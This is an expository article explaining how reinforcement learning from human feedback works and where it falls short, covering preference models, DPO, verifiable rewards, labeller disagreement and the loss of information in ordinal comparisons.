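# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and its limits, compared with rewards from task outcomes

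## How language models are trained on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers show people two or more answers to the same prompt and record which one they like better. They train a second network to predict those choices, then adjust the language model until its answers score well with that network. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and it is still in use. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) names it as one of two reinforcement-learning techniques that have proved highly effective on language models. The other, newer technique takes its rewards from programs instead of people.

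RLHF comes late in training. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. After this stage, the model simply continues whatever text it receives. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other training after pretraining, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

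Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so the training signal has to come from people. Developers start by having people write ideal answers for the model to imitate. But good answers are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is no single correct text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one.

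In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The reward is the number that training adjusts the policy to increase. An episode is one complete attempt that receives a reward, such as a whole game for a chess program or a single answer for a chatbot in standard RLHF. Standard RLHF starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on human-written answers.

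1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A paid labeller reads both and marks the better one. This mark is a preference comparison.
3. Developers train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, so that the answers people preferred get the higher numbers.
4. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards the high scorers. A charge for moving away from the starting model, the KL penalty, limits the shift.

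In step 4, the reward model replaces the labellers and scores every answer the policy tries, so no person reads these answers.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Researchers were studying how to learn behaviour from preferences by 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). The line of work that led to chatbots began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent moving and chose the better clip. Contractors needed three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each and went less well. The more interesting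 test was a backflip, for which nobody had a reward function. With 900 comparisons, which took under an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. The team asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agents did.

OpenAI then applied the method to text. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes fine-tuning a model with 774 million parameters, using 60,000 human labels for summarisation. It also reports that the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, because labellers who had been asked only to ensure accuracy favoured such sentences. At this stage labellers picked the best of four texts. According to Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, labellers began comparing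 pairs in the summarisation work that followed.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) supervised the labellers far more closely and collected 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Part of the gain came from length, because the feedback models wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference by about five points, but people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model over the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

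InstructGPT widened the task from summaries to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's models. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,207 training prompts. Customers had written 26,584 of the prompts and the contractors the rest. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons, and the whole set yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million, counting ties. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so the team switched to processing all the pairs from a prompt at once. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. They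 preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, the pretrained model behind it, in 85% of comparisons.

### Turning choices into scores

A comparison is ordinal feedback: it records which answer is better and nothing about the margin. The optimiser in step 4 needs a cardinal quantity, one with a size, because it has to trade a small gain on some answers against a large loss on others. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, supplies the size by assumption. Give every answer a hidden score r, and suppose that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

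P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

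Used in reverse, the formula converts choice frequencies into differences in score. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, A scores one unit higher than B. This is a strong assumption, because the difference then depends on how often people prefer an answer and not on how much better they find it. An answer that everybody finds slightly better gets a larger lead than one that three people in four find enormously better.

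To fit the scores, developers usually take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts tokens, and put in its place a layer with a single output. They then minimise

loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

where x is the prompt, y_w the answer the labeller preferred, y_l the other one, and E the average over the comparisons. If the network puts the preferred answer ahead by 1, that comparison adds 0.31 to the average. If it puts the preferred answer behind by 1, the comparison adds 1.31. Most of the pressure therefore falls on pairs that the network has in the wrong order.

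The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so, as Liu and colleagues note, pairwise data can identify only score differences. The zero point is arbitrary; Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Labellers also never compared a good poem with a good recipe, so if the reward model scores one above the other, the difference comes from how the network happened to generalise.

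### Optimising the policy

Once the reward model is fixed, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's answers, and π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gave. β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

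Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It helps prevent the policy from collapsing onto one stock answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. A policy that strays further can start to exploit the reward model's errors.

This maximisation has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work:

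π∗(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

To prove that π∗ is optimal, we write r as β log exp(r/β) and merge it with the logarithm inside the KL term. The objective then becomes −β · KL(π ‖ π∗) plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when π = π∗. The optimal policy is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

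Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely at the start, with scores of 1 and 0, and β = 0.5. The formula multiplies the odds of the better answer by e^(1/0.5) = e², about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%. The average score rises from 0.5 to 0.88, the penalty subtracts 0.16, and the objective comes to 0.72. A policy that always gave the better answer would score 1 but incur a penalty of 0.35, for a total of 0.65. The optimal policy therefore still gives the worse answer about one time in eight. The result also depends on the starting odds. If the reference model's odds had been 1,000 to 1 in favour of the worse answer, the same factor would only have reduced them to about 135 to 1.

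The choice of β also determines how much training amplifies a mild preference. A score gap of 1 means that labellers choose the better answer at odds of 2.7 to 1, and so choose the other answer 27% of the time. With β = 1, training multiplies the policy's odds of giving the better answer rather than the other by 2.7. With β = 0.5 it multiplies them by 2.7 squared, and with β = 0.1 by 2.7 to the tenth power, about 22,000. At β = 0.1 the model therefore almost always chooses the better answer over the other, at least where the reference model gave both a reasonable chance.

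Nobody can compute π∗ directly for a real model, because turning the right-hand side into probabilities requires summing over every possible answer. Developers approximate it by trial and error, traditionally with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO samples answers, raises the probability of those that score better than expected, lowers the probability of the rest, and limits the size of each update. InstructGPT's PPO stage used 31,144 customer prompts.

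Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of both the separate reward model and the sampling. It starts from the solution above and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π∗(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the intractable sum. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Both scores contain the same Z(x), so it cancels, and what remains expresses the probability of a human choice through the policy and the reference model alone. Developers can then minimise the reward-model loss from the previous section with β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) in the place of r(x, y), and so train the language model on the comparisons directly. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. The saving is in computation: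 DPO uses the same kind of comparisons and the same assumption about what they mean.

### One prompt, one answer, one score

In the 2017 experiments, actions affected later steps in the episode. A robot that leaned too far forward fell over, and the agent's total reward was a sum over many steps. RLHF for language models removed these later steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a "bandit environment", which presents a random customer prompt, takes one response, returns the reward model's score and ends the episode.

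The term "bandit" comes from slot machines, which are also called one-armed bandits. A player pulls a lever and collects a payout, without changing the odds of the next pull. The bandit is contextual if the player sees some information before choosing a lever. In RLHF, that information is the prompt. The answer doesn't affect any later state, because the next prompt comes from the dataset regardless of what the policy wrote.

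One of OpenAI's illustrative prompts is a chat in which a customer has just asked to cancel a subscription. The policy writes the assistant's next line, and the reward model scores it. The next prompt might be unrelated, such as a request for a story about a bear. The policy can take earlier turns of the chat into account because they are part of the prompt, but the score does not depend on what happens afterward, such as whether the cancellation went through or whether the customer had to write again.

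Kaufmann and colleagues give a second description of the same training, in which each token is an action and the text so far is the state. The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because the next state is always the old text plus one token, with no response from an outside environment, and the reward still arrives only after the last token. The problem of credit assignment is easier to see in the token description, since the algorithm receives one reward for the whole answer and has to determine which of several hundred tokens contributed to it.

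### Rewards that a program computes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. A test suite runs the policy's code, a checker compares its answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or a proof checker accepts or rejects its formal proof. The rest of the training setup, including PPO, can stay the same. An RLHF score is a prediction of what a reader would think of an attempt, whereas an RLVR reward depends on the result of running or checking it. Lambert credits RLVR with better performance in verifiable domains, and training on preferences mainly with style and with tastes that are hard to quantify. RLVR needs tasks with checkable results. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the InstructGPT prompts, and no test suite exists for most of those tasks.

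### Questions to ask of any reward

Critics and defenders of RLHF both call its signal sparse, external or statistical. Each of these words refers to more than one property, so it helps to ask the same six questions about every reward.

| Question | RLHF, as in InstructGPT | A test suite for code |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what produces it? | A network fitted to the rankings of about 40 contractors | A program running tests that somebody wrote |
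| Before or after the consequences? | Before: nobody has acted on the answer | After the code has run, but before anyone relies on it |
| Over what span? | One answer | One attempt, from a single function to a long task |
| Ordinal or cardinal? | Ordinal labels, which Bradley-Terry turns into cardinal scores | Pass or fail, or the share of tests passed |
| How noisy? | Contractors agreed 73% of the time | The same code normally gets the same verdict, though the tests may be incomplete |
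| How often? | Labels: one ranking per prompt, in advance. Scores: one per sampled answer | One result per attempt, at the end |

Feedback in RLHF is sparse in two ways. Human labels are scarce, because people rank a limited set of answers and the reward model has to score the rest. The reward model can score as many answers as the developers sample, so the shortage of labels doesn't limit how many scores the policy gets. Rewards are also sparse within an episode, because each answer gets only one number. Rewards from a test suite are sparse in the same way, and can be sparser when an agent takes hundreds of steps before any test runs.

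Rewards from human feedback and from task outcomes both originate outside the policy. In RLHF, the person judging an answer is also usually not the person who asked for it. Customers wrote most of InstructGPT's prompts and contractors judged the answers, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that a labeller who sees only the prompt may mistake what the user wanted.

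The word "statistical" distinguishes the two rewards better than "external" or "sparse" does. An RLHF score is an estimate fitted to a sample of choices by people who disagree with one another, and a different group of contractors would have produced somewhat different scores, whereas a passed test is not an estimate of anyone's opinion. The training algorithm is statistical in both cases, because it estimates how to change the policy from a limited number of sampled attempts. The objection that the reward is external and sparse applies to unit tests as well, so an objection specific to RLHF has to be about what labellers can tell from reading an answer and how the fitted score represents their judgements.

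## What a human comparison records and what it leaves out

A preference comparison records one choice by one person. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of answers from many language models. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions can change and suggested checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer. The comparison does not record the reason, which could have been the correct name, the fuller reply or the careful tone. It also does not record how much better the answer was, or whether another person would have made the same choice.

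### How often people agree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time in 2022, and newer figures are similar. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts picked the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so researchers often rescale agreement into a kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The experts' kappa was 0.43 overall, 0.50 for reports on law and regulation, 0.37 for daily life, and 0.35 for the arts.

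A model can predict one person's choices more often than two people agree with each other. Suppose a share p of experts favours the more popular report in every pair. Two experts then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 71.4% when p is 83%. A model that always picked the more popular report would match 83% of individual choices. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats 71.4% as the practical upper bound for a model trained on these labels, but that holds only if the experts are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others. Otherwise the upper bound is higher, up to about 83%.

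Much of the disagreement between labellers is about whether either answer is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. The researchers left out one person who agreed less with the rest. Among the other five, agreement was 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is scaled like kappa. In 63% of disagreements between two people, one had called a tie and the other had picked an answer. When both picked an answer, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Labellers who must choose one of two answers can't report a tie, so the dataset records an arbitrary pick as a preference.

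People are also inconsistent with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and the answers differed in how they used a chatbot's memory of the user, which is largely a matter of taste. The scale also included "about the same", so some people may have switched to that rather than to the other answer. Even so, some of the apparent disagreement between people probably comes from individuals changing their own judgments.

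None of these figures measures whether the labellers were right, because people can agree on a mistake.

### One score for people who differ

The Bradley-Terry model treats all disagreement as noise around a single hidden score for each response. If every person picks A over B 60% of the time, the reward model scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The data and the fitted gap are the same if 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B.

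The two cases need different treatment when some people have more at stake than others. Suppose answer A is worth 1 to 60% of people and −5 to the other 40%, while answer B is worth 0 to everyone. If people always choose what is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. But A's mean value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, so people would be better off with B on average. Training with a weak KL penalty then amplifies the error. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of giving A rather than B by about 58.

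Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a labeller's judgement but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is or which instructions they followed. They imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns from its users' choices. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but it deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college.

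They also prove what the fitted score measures in such cases. Given unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of answers, Bradley-Terry scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda counts. The Borda count of an answer is the average probability that it beats another answer:

BC(a) = (1/N) · Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

where N is the number of answers. Voters know the same rule as a points system, in which each voter's last choice earns 0 points, the next one up earns 1, and so on.

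The Borda count is the same as majority rule when there are two answers, but with three or more it can overrule the majority. Suppose three labellers rank the answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B by three votes to two, but B earns 7 points and A only 6. Without C in the comparison, A would win. So a reward model's ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the developers included. B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. But the rule also rewards dishonesty, because if two of A's three supporters pretend to like B least, B drops to 5 points and A wins.

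The Borda count depends on where an answer stands in each person's ranking and ignores the distances between places. A last place therefore lowers an answer's score by the same amount whether the answer would ruin that person or is merely the one they like least. Siththaranjan and colleagues see a benefit in this, because a rule that gave full weight to intensity could let the people with the most extreme preferences decide. They also show that the fitted scores do rank answers by mean value if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition, because information about the grant divides users much more than other content does. In general, no algorithm can recover the ranking by mean value from comparisons, because populations with different mean values can produce exactly the same comparisons.

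They then looked for the effect in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Labellers had judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, and a reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which standard applied. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time. A model trained on the harmlessness half did so 3.7% of the time, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Training on both halves gave 25.1%. To reduce this rate, the researchers fitted a range of possible scores to each answer instead of a single number. Ranking answers by the bottom of that range cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The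 method used no information about the two standards behind the labels.

Noise in individual choices can make the averaging problem smaller. In the earlier example, A makes 60% of people better off by 1 and the others worse off by 5. If each person now chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the people who gain pick A only 73% of the time, because they have little at stake, and the people who lose pick it less than 1% of the time. A wins only 44% of the comparisons, so B correctly comes out ahead. But if all the stakes are three times as large, the people who gain pick A 95% of the time, and A wins 57% of the comparisons despite being the worse answer. The logistic curve is nearly flat at both ends, so beyond a few units a stronger preference hardly changes anyone's choices.

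Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad this can get. They define distortion as the best average value any policy could give people, divided by the average value the learned policy gives them, in the worst case. Each person's values lie between 0 and 1, and a factor s sets how reliably people choose what they value more. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

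(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

With s = 1, a person facing the largest possible difference picks the better answer 73% of the time, and the bound is 1.08. With s = 5, that person picks it 99% of the time, and the bound is 2.5. For large s, RLHF's distortion is at least about s, roughly twice the bound, and it can grow exponentially with s when the policy has to stay close to a reference model. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, achieves the bound. These results describe worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues do not claim that typical users resemble them.

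Part of the loss comes from giving everyone the same thing. Suppose half of all users value only answer 1 and half value only answer 2. Any fixed mix of the two gives people, on average, half of what they could have, while a policy that depends on each user's group can satisfy everybody. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an algorithm that learns such a policy from one comparison per user, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. A chatbot could infer a user's group from settings or stored memories, but it would miss differences that appear in neither.

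### The order without the size

Comparisons can mislead even when nobody disagrees. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) assumes unlimited comparisons from a labeller who never makes a mistake. In this setting, the conflict is between prompts rather than people.

In their smallest example, a model has three strategies for answering but cannot tell three prompts apart, so it has to use the same strategy for all three prompts. The table adds numbers to this example.

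| Strategy | Value on prompt 1 | Value on prompt 2 | Value on prompt 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

The labeller ranks the strategies A, C, B on the first two prompts and B, C, A on the third. RLHF would choose A, which gets the most points, although C is worth more in total. C is never the best strategy, but it never fails. Suppose C were worth only 0.1 on each prompt. The labeller would give the same rankings, but C's total would be 0.3 and A would be the right choice. An algorithm given only the rankings cannot distinguish the two cases.

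To generalise this, Zhao and colleagues use a simple model of post-training, the stage of training that includes RLHF. In it, pretraining gives the language model a fixed set S of strategies. The language model turns each prompt into an internal representation, and a routing rule turns that representation into probabilities over the strategies. Post-training can change the routing rule and, within limits, the representations, but it cannot add a strategy. Researchers disagree about whether real post-training adds new abilities. There are far more prompts than strategies or representations, so the language model must treat many different prompts alike.

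Under these assumptions, for any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns only from rankings, there is a set of values for which the best reachable policy beats the learned one by a factor of order √|S|.

1. Divide the prompts into k groups that the model cannot reliably tell apart, however it is trained. Each group has its own favourite strategy and ranks the others in a fixed order.
2. Let the algorithm see all the rankings and settle on a policy. Among the prompts that look alike to the model, the policy must use at least one of the k favourites no more than 1/k of the time.
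3. Now choose the values. In the group with that neglected favourite, make the favourite worth nearly 1 and everything else nearly 0. In the other groups, make every strategy worth about 1/|S|. The rankings stay the same.

The neglected group makes up about 1/k of the prompts, and the learned policy uses that group's favourite strategy at most 1/k of the time, so it earns about 1/k² from that group and about 1/|S| from the rest. A policy that always used that strategy would earn about 1/k, which is about √|S|/2 times as much when k = √|S|. This proves that even unlimited comparisons cannot guarantee a good policy. It does not predict the loss on an ordinary task, where the values are not chosen to defeat the algorithm and nobody knows how to count a model's strategies.

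Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem from voting theory under which collecting about log²|S| numerical judgements per voter keeps the loss within a constant factor, however large the number of strategies |S| is. Prompts take the place of voters here, so labellers would still have to score some answers to every prompt.

A cheaper option is to tell labellers to call a tie unless one answer is clearly better. In the table, A and C would then tie on the first two prompts and split the points. C, the best strategy, would win with 4 points, ahead of A with 3 and B with 2. Zhao and colleagues expect this to help only on a narrow set of problems, such as those where success is close to yes or no. Labellers would also have to agree on what counts as a tie, which the annotators in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* disagreed about more than anything else.

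### Comparisons that penalise checking

Zhao and colleagues suspect that this problem is especially severe for reasoning. When a model backtracks, it stops partway through a solution to check or redo a step. This wastes effort on problems it would have solved anyway, but it prevents some wrong answers.

Suppose a direct strategy solves 70 problems out of 100, and a backtracking strategy solves the same 70 and 25 more. If a correct answer earns 1 point and backtracking loses 0.05 points per problem for its extra length, the direct strategy scores 70 and backtracking scores 90. A labeller who spots every error still prefers the shorter, direct answer on 75 problems: the 70 where both are right and the 5 where both are wrong. If the model cannot tell in advance which problems need checking, rankings favour the direct strategy by 75 to 25. Rewards from a program that checks only the final answers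 would favour backtracking by 95 to 70.

To test whether labellers penalise backtracking, the researchers took 50 questions each from MATH (competition mathematics) and LiveBench. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote ten answers to each question, and the researchers picked pairs of correct answers, one with backtracking and one without (the direct answer). A stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, acted as the labeller. Following instructions modelled on InstructGPT's, it chose the direct answer in 78% of the MATH pairs. In the LiveBench pairs, it chose the direct answer 52% of the time and the backtracking answer 41% of the time. When asked only which answer was better, it chose the direct one in 94% of the MATH pairs and 70% of the LiveBench pairs.

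Each of these pairs contained the longest backtracking answer and the shortest direct one, so length could explain the result. The team therefore repeated the test with the shortest correct answer of each kind. Under the InstructGPT-style instructions, the labeller still chose the direct answer in 72% of the MATH pairs and 56% of the LiveBench pairs.

Every answer in the experiment was correct, so labellers had good reason to prefer the direct one. The experiment had no pairs in which backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one, where labellers would favour backtracking. It therefore measures how much backtracking lowers an answer's chance of being preferred, but not how much it raises that chance by correcting errors. The team did not train a model on the labels to see which effect is larger.

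The labeller was also a language model. Its choices are direct evidence about training on labels from such a model, as some developers do, but only indirect evidence about people, who might find visible checking tedious or reassuring. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each item, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. A language-model judge matched the most common human label much better where people agreed with one another. A simulated labeller is therefore a weak substitute for people in choosing between two correct answers, which is largely a matter of taste.

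### When noise reveals strength

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They prove that reinforcement-learning algorithms designed for numerical rewards can learn from comparisons without needing more attempts at the task, provided the algorithms still work when the reward contains small errors. Their proof assumes that one true reward function exists and that the chance of preferring one attempt to another depends on the difference in reward through a known curve, such as the logistic. The curve's slope must be at least some α > 0 over the whole range of differences.

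Their method keeps a list of every reward function that fits the comparisons so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new attempt, the method checks whether the functions on the list give roughly the same value for how much better the attempt is than a fixed reference attempt. If they do, it uses that value without asking anyone. If they don't, people compare the two attempts many times, and the method uses the curve to convert the new attempt's win rate into a reward. On the logistic curve, for example, an attempt that wins 88% of the time is 2 units better than the reference. The number of comparisons depends on how complicated the reward function could be, not on how many attempts the algorithm makes.

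The number of comparisons needed also grows with 1/α², where α is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest difference in the range. That slope is about 0.0066 at a difference of 5 and 0.000045 at a difference of 10, so widening the range from 5 to 10 multiplies 1/α² by about 21,000. At a difference of 10, people choose the worse attempt about once in 22,000 comparisons, so it takes a huge number of comparisons to tell a difference of 10 from a difference of 9.

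This result differs from Zhao and colleagues' because it assumes that people's mistakes reveal the strength of their preferences by a known rule. Wang and colleagues show that their guarantee fails without this assumption. Suppose people always prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 and outcome 2 to outcome 3, and the policy has to choose between outcome 2 for certain and a coin toss between the other two. It should take outcome 2 if the three outcomes are worth 0.5, 0 and −1, but toss the coin if they are worth 1, 0 and −0.5. Both sets of values fit every comparison people could make between these outcomes.

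Noise alone isn't enough, because the curve has to be known as well. In another of their examples, outcome 1 beats outcome 2 in 70% of comparisons, outcome 2 beats outcome 3 in 80%, and outcome 1 beats outcome 3 in 90.3%. Under the logistic curve the outcomes are worth 0.85, 0 and −1.39. Under a curve that is straight in the middle and flatter towards the ends, they are worth 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now offer a 61% chance of outcome 1 and a 39% chance of outcome 3 as the alternative to outcome 2. The logistic values favour outcome 2 and the other values favour the gamble, both by a narrow margin. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, in which case outcome 2 wins under both curves.)

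The two results are therefore consistent, and they imply that a labeller who never errs reveals less about strength of preference than one who errs predictably. Zhao and colleagues add a case in which even predictable errors don't reveal how much one prompt matters relative to another. They assume that people choose answer i over answer j with probability u_i/(u_i + u_j), where u is an answer's value. Values of 1 and 0.5 on one prompt then produce the same choice probabilities as values of 0.01 and 0.005 on another, so the labels can't show that the first prompt matters a hundred times more. In this setting the worst-case loss grows in proportion to |S| itself.

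Real labellers do seem to waver more over small differences, as the favourable assumption requires. The repeat comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest this, but 75 comparisons are far too few to show how consistency changes with the size of the difference. It seems less likely that the same relationship holds for every kind of prompt. As Whitfill and Slocum point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), people would choose the version without an obvious spelling mistake about as reliably as the version without dangerous medical advice, even though the medical advice matters far more.

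Wang and colleagues' method also depends on repeated comparisons, which are rare in real datasets. A reward model makes up for this by pooling similar pairs. In the simplest version, which Liu and colleagues describe, the model fits scores by logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. But the pooled frequencies then mix one person's wavering with disagreement between people, and only the wavering is evidence of how strongly a person feels.

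### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum collected the missing information directly. They asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and gathered more than 25,000 such amounts. According to the labellers, each judgement took 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. Money has a meaningful scale, since five dollars are worth five times one dollar, while nobody can say that five stars are worth five times one star. The reward model is then fitted by minimising

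(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

where w is the amount a labeller would pay to get y′ instead of y. Whitfill and Slocum also adapted DPO, the method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, to use the amounts.

A direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could judge each model as a whole. DPO with payment amounts matched the labeller's choice of model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods gave different results in only 48 cases, so the ranking without amounts was usually enough. In those 48, the version with amounts was right 92% of the time.

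They also trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on the full dataset, one using the amounts and one using ordinary DPO. On new pairs, the two gave the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% of the time with amounts and 51.1% without. When they weighted each pair by what labellers would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On pairs that differed only in style, ordinary DPO did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%. Training on amounts seems to have favoured large improvements over small ones, as intended.

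The labellers never had to pay, and there were only five of them. The researchers also divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, to put everyone on the same scale. The scaled amounts help a developer compare what is at stake on different prompts, but they don't solve the problem of the 60% who gain 1 and the 40% who lose 5, because the scaling assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall.

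A good argument for sticking with comparisons is that people make them more consistently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality both by comparing pairs and by rating single items from 1 to 5. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 when it came from comparisons, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when it came from ratings. One expert's average rating was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of ratings that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%, so experts used the same number to mean different things. Willingness to pay avoids some of this problem because people still judge the difference between two answers. Combining many plain comparisons with fewer willingness-to-pay amounts would also fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that a limited supply of numerical judgments can repair much of the damage.

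### Total reward or regret

All of these results assume that people compare the value of two finished things. When people judge part of a longer task, they may be comparing something else. Christiano and colleagues, who showed people short clips of simulated robots, assumed that a viewer prefers the clip with the larger total reward. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, proposed that people respond to regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best that was possible from where it started. If actions have predictable results, then

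regret = V(start) − (reward collected + V(end))

where V is the most that could still be earned from a given position.

Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a target and loses 1 for every step. From five steps away, the most it can earn is 5. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the target. It has lost 2 and can still earn 7, so its regret is 5 − (−2 + 7) = 0. In the other, it takes two steps away from the target. It has also lost 2, but it can now earn only 3, so its regret is 4. The total reward is the same in both clips, so a model based on total reward predicts that viewers will choose between them at random. A model based on regret predicts that they will prefer the clip in which the robot heads for the target, which seems much more likely.

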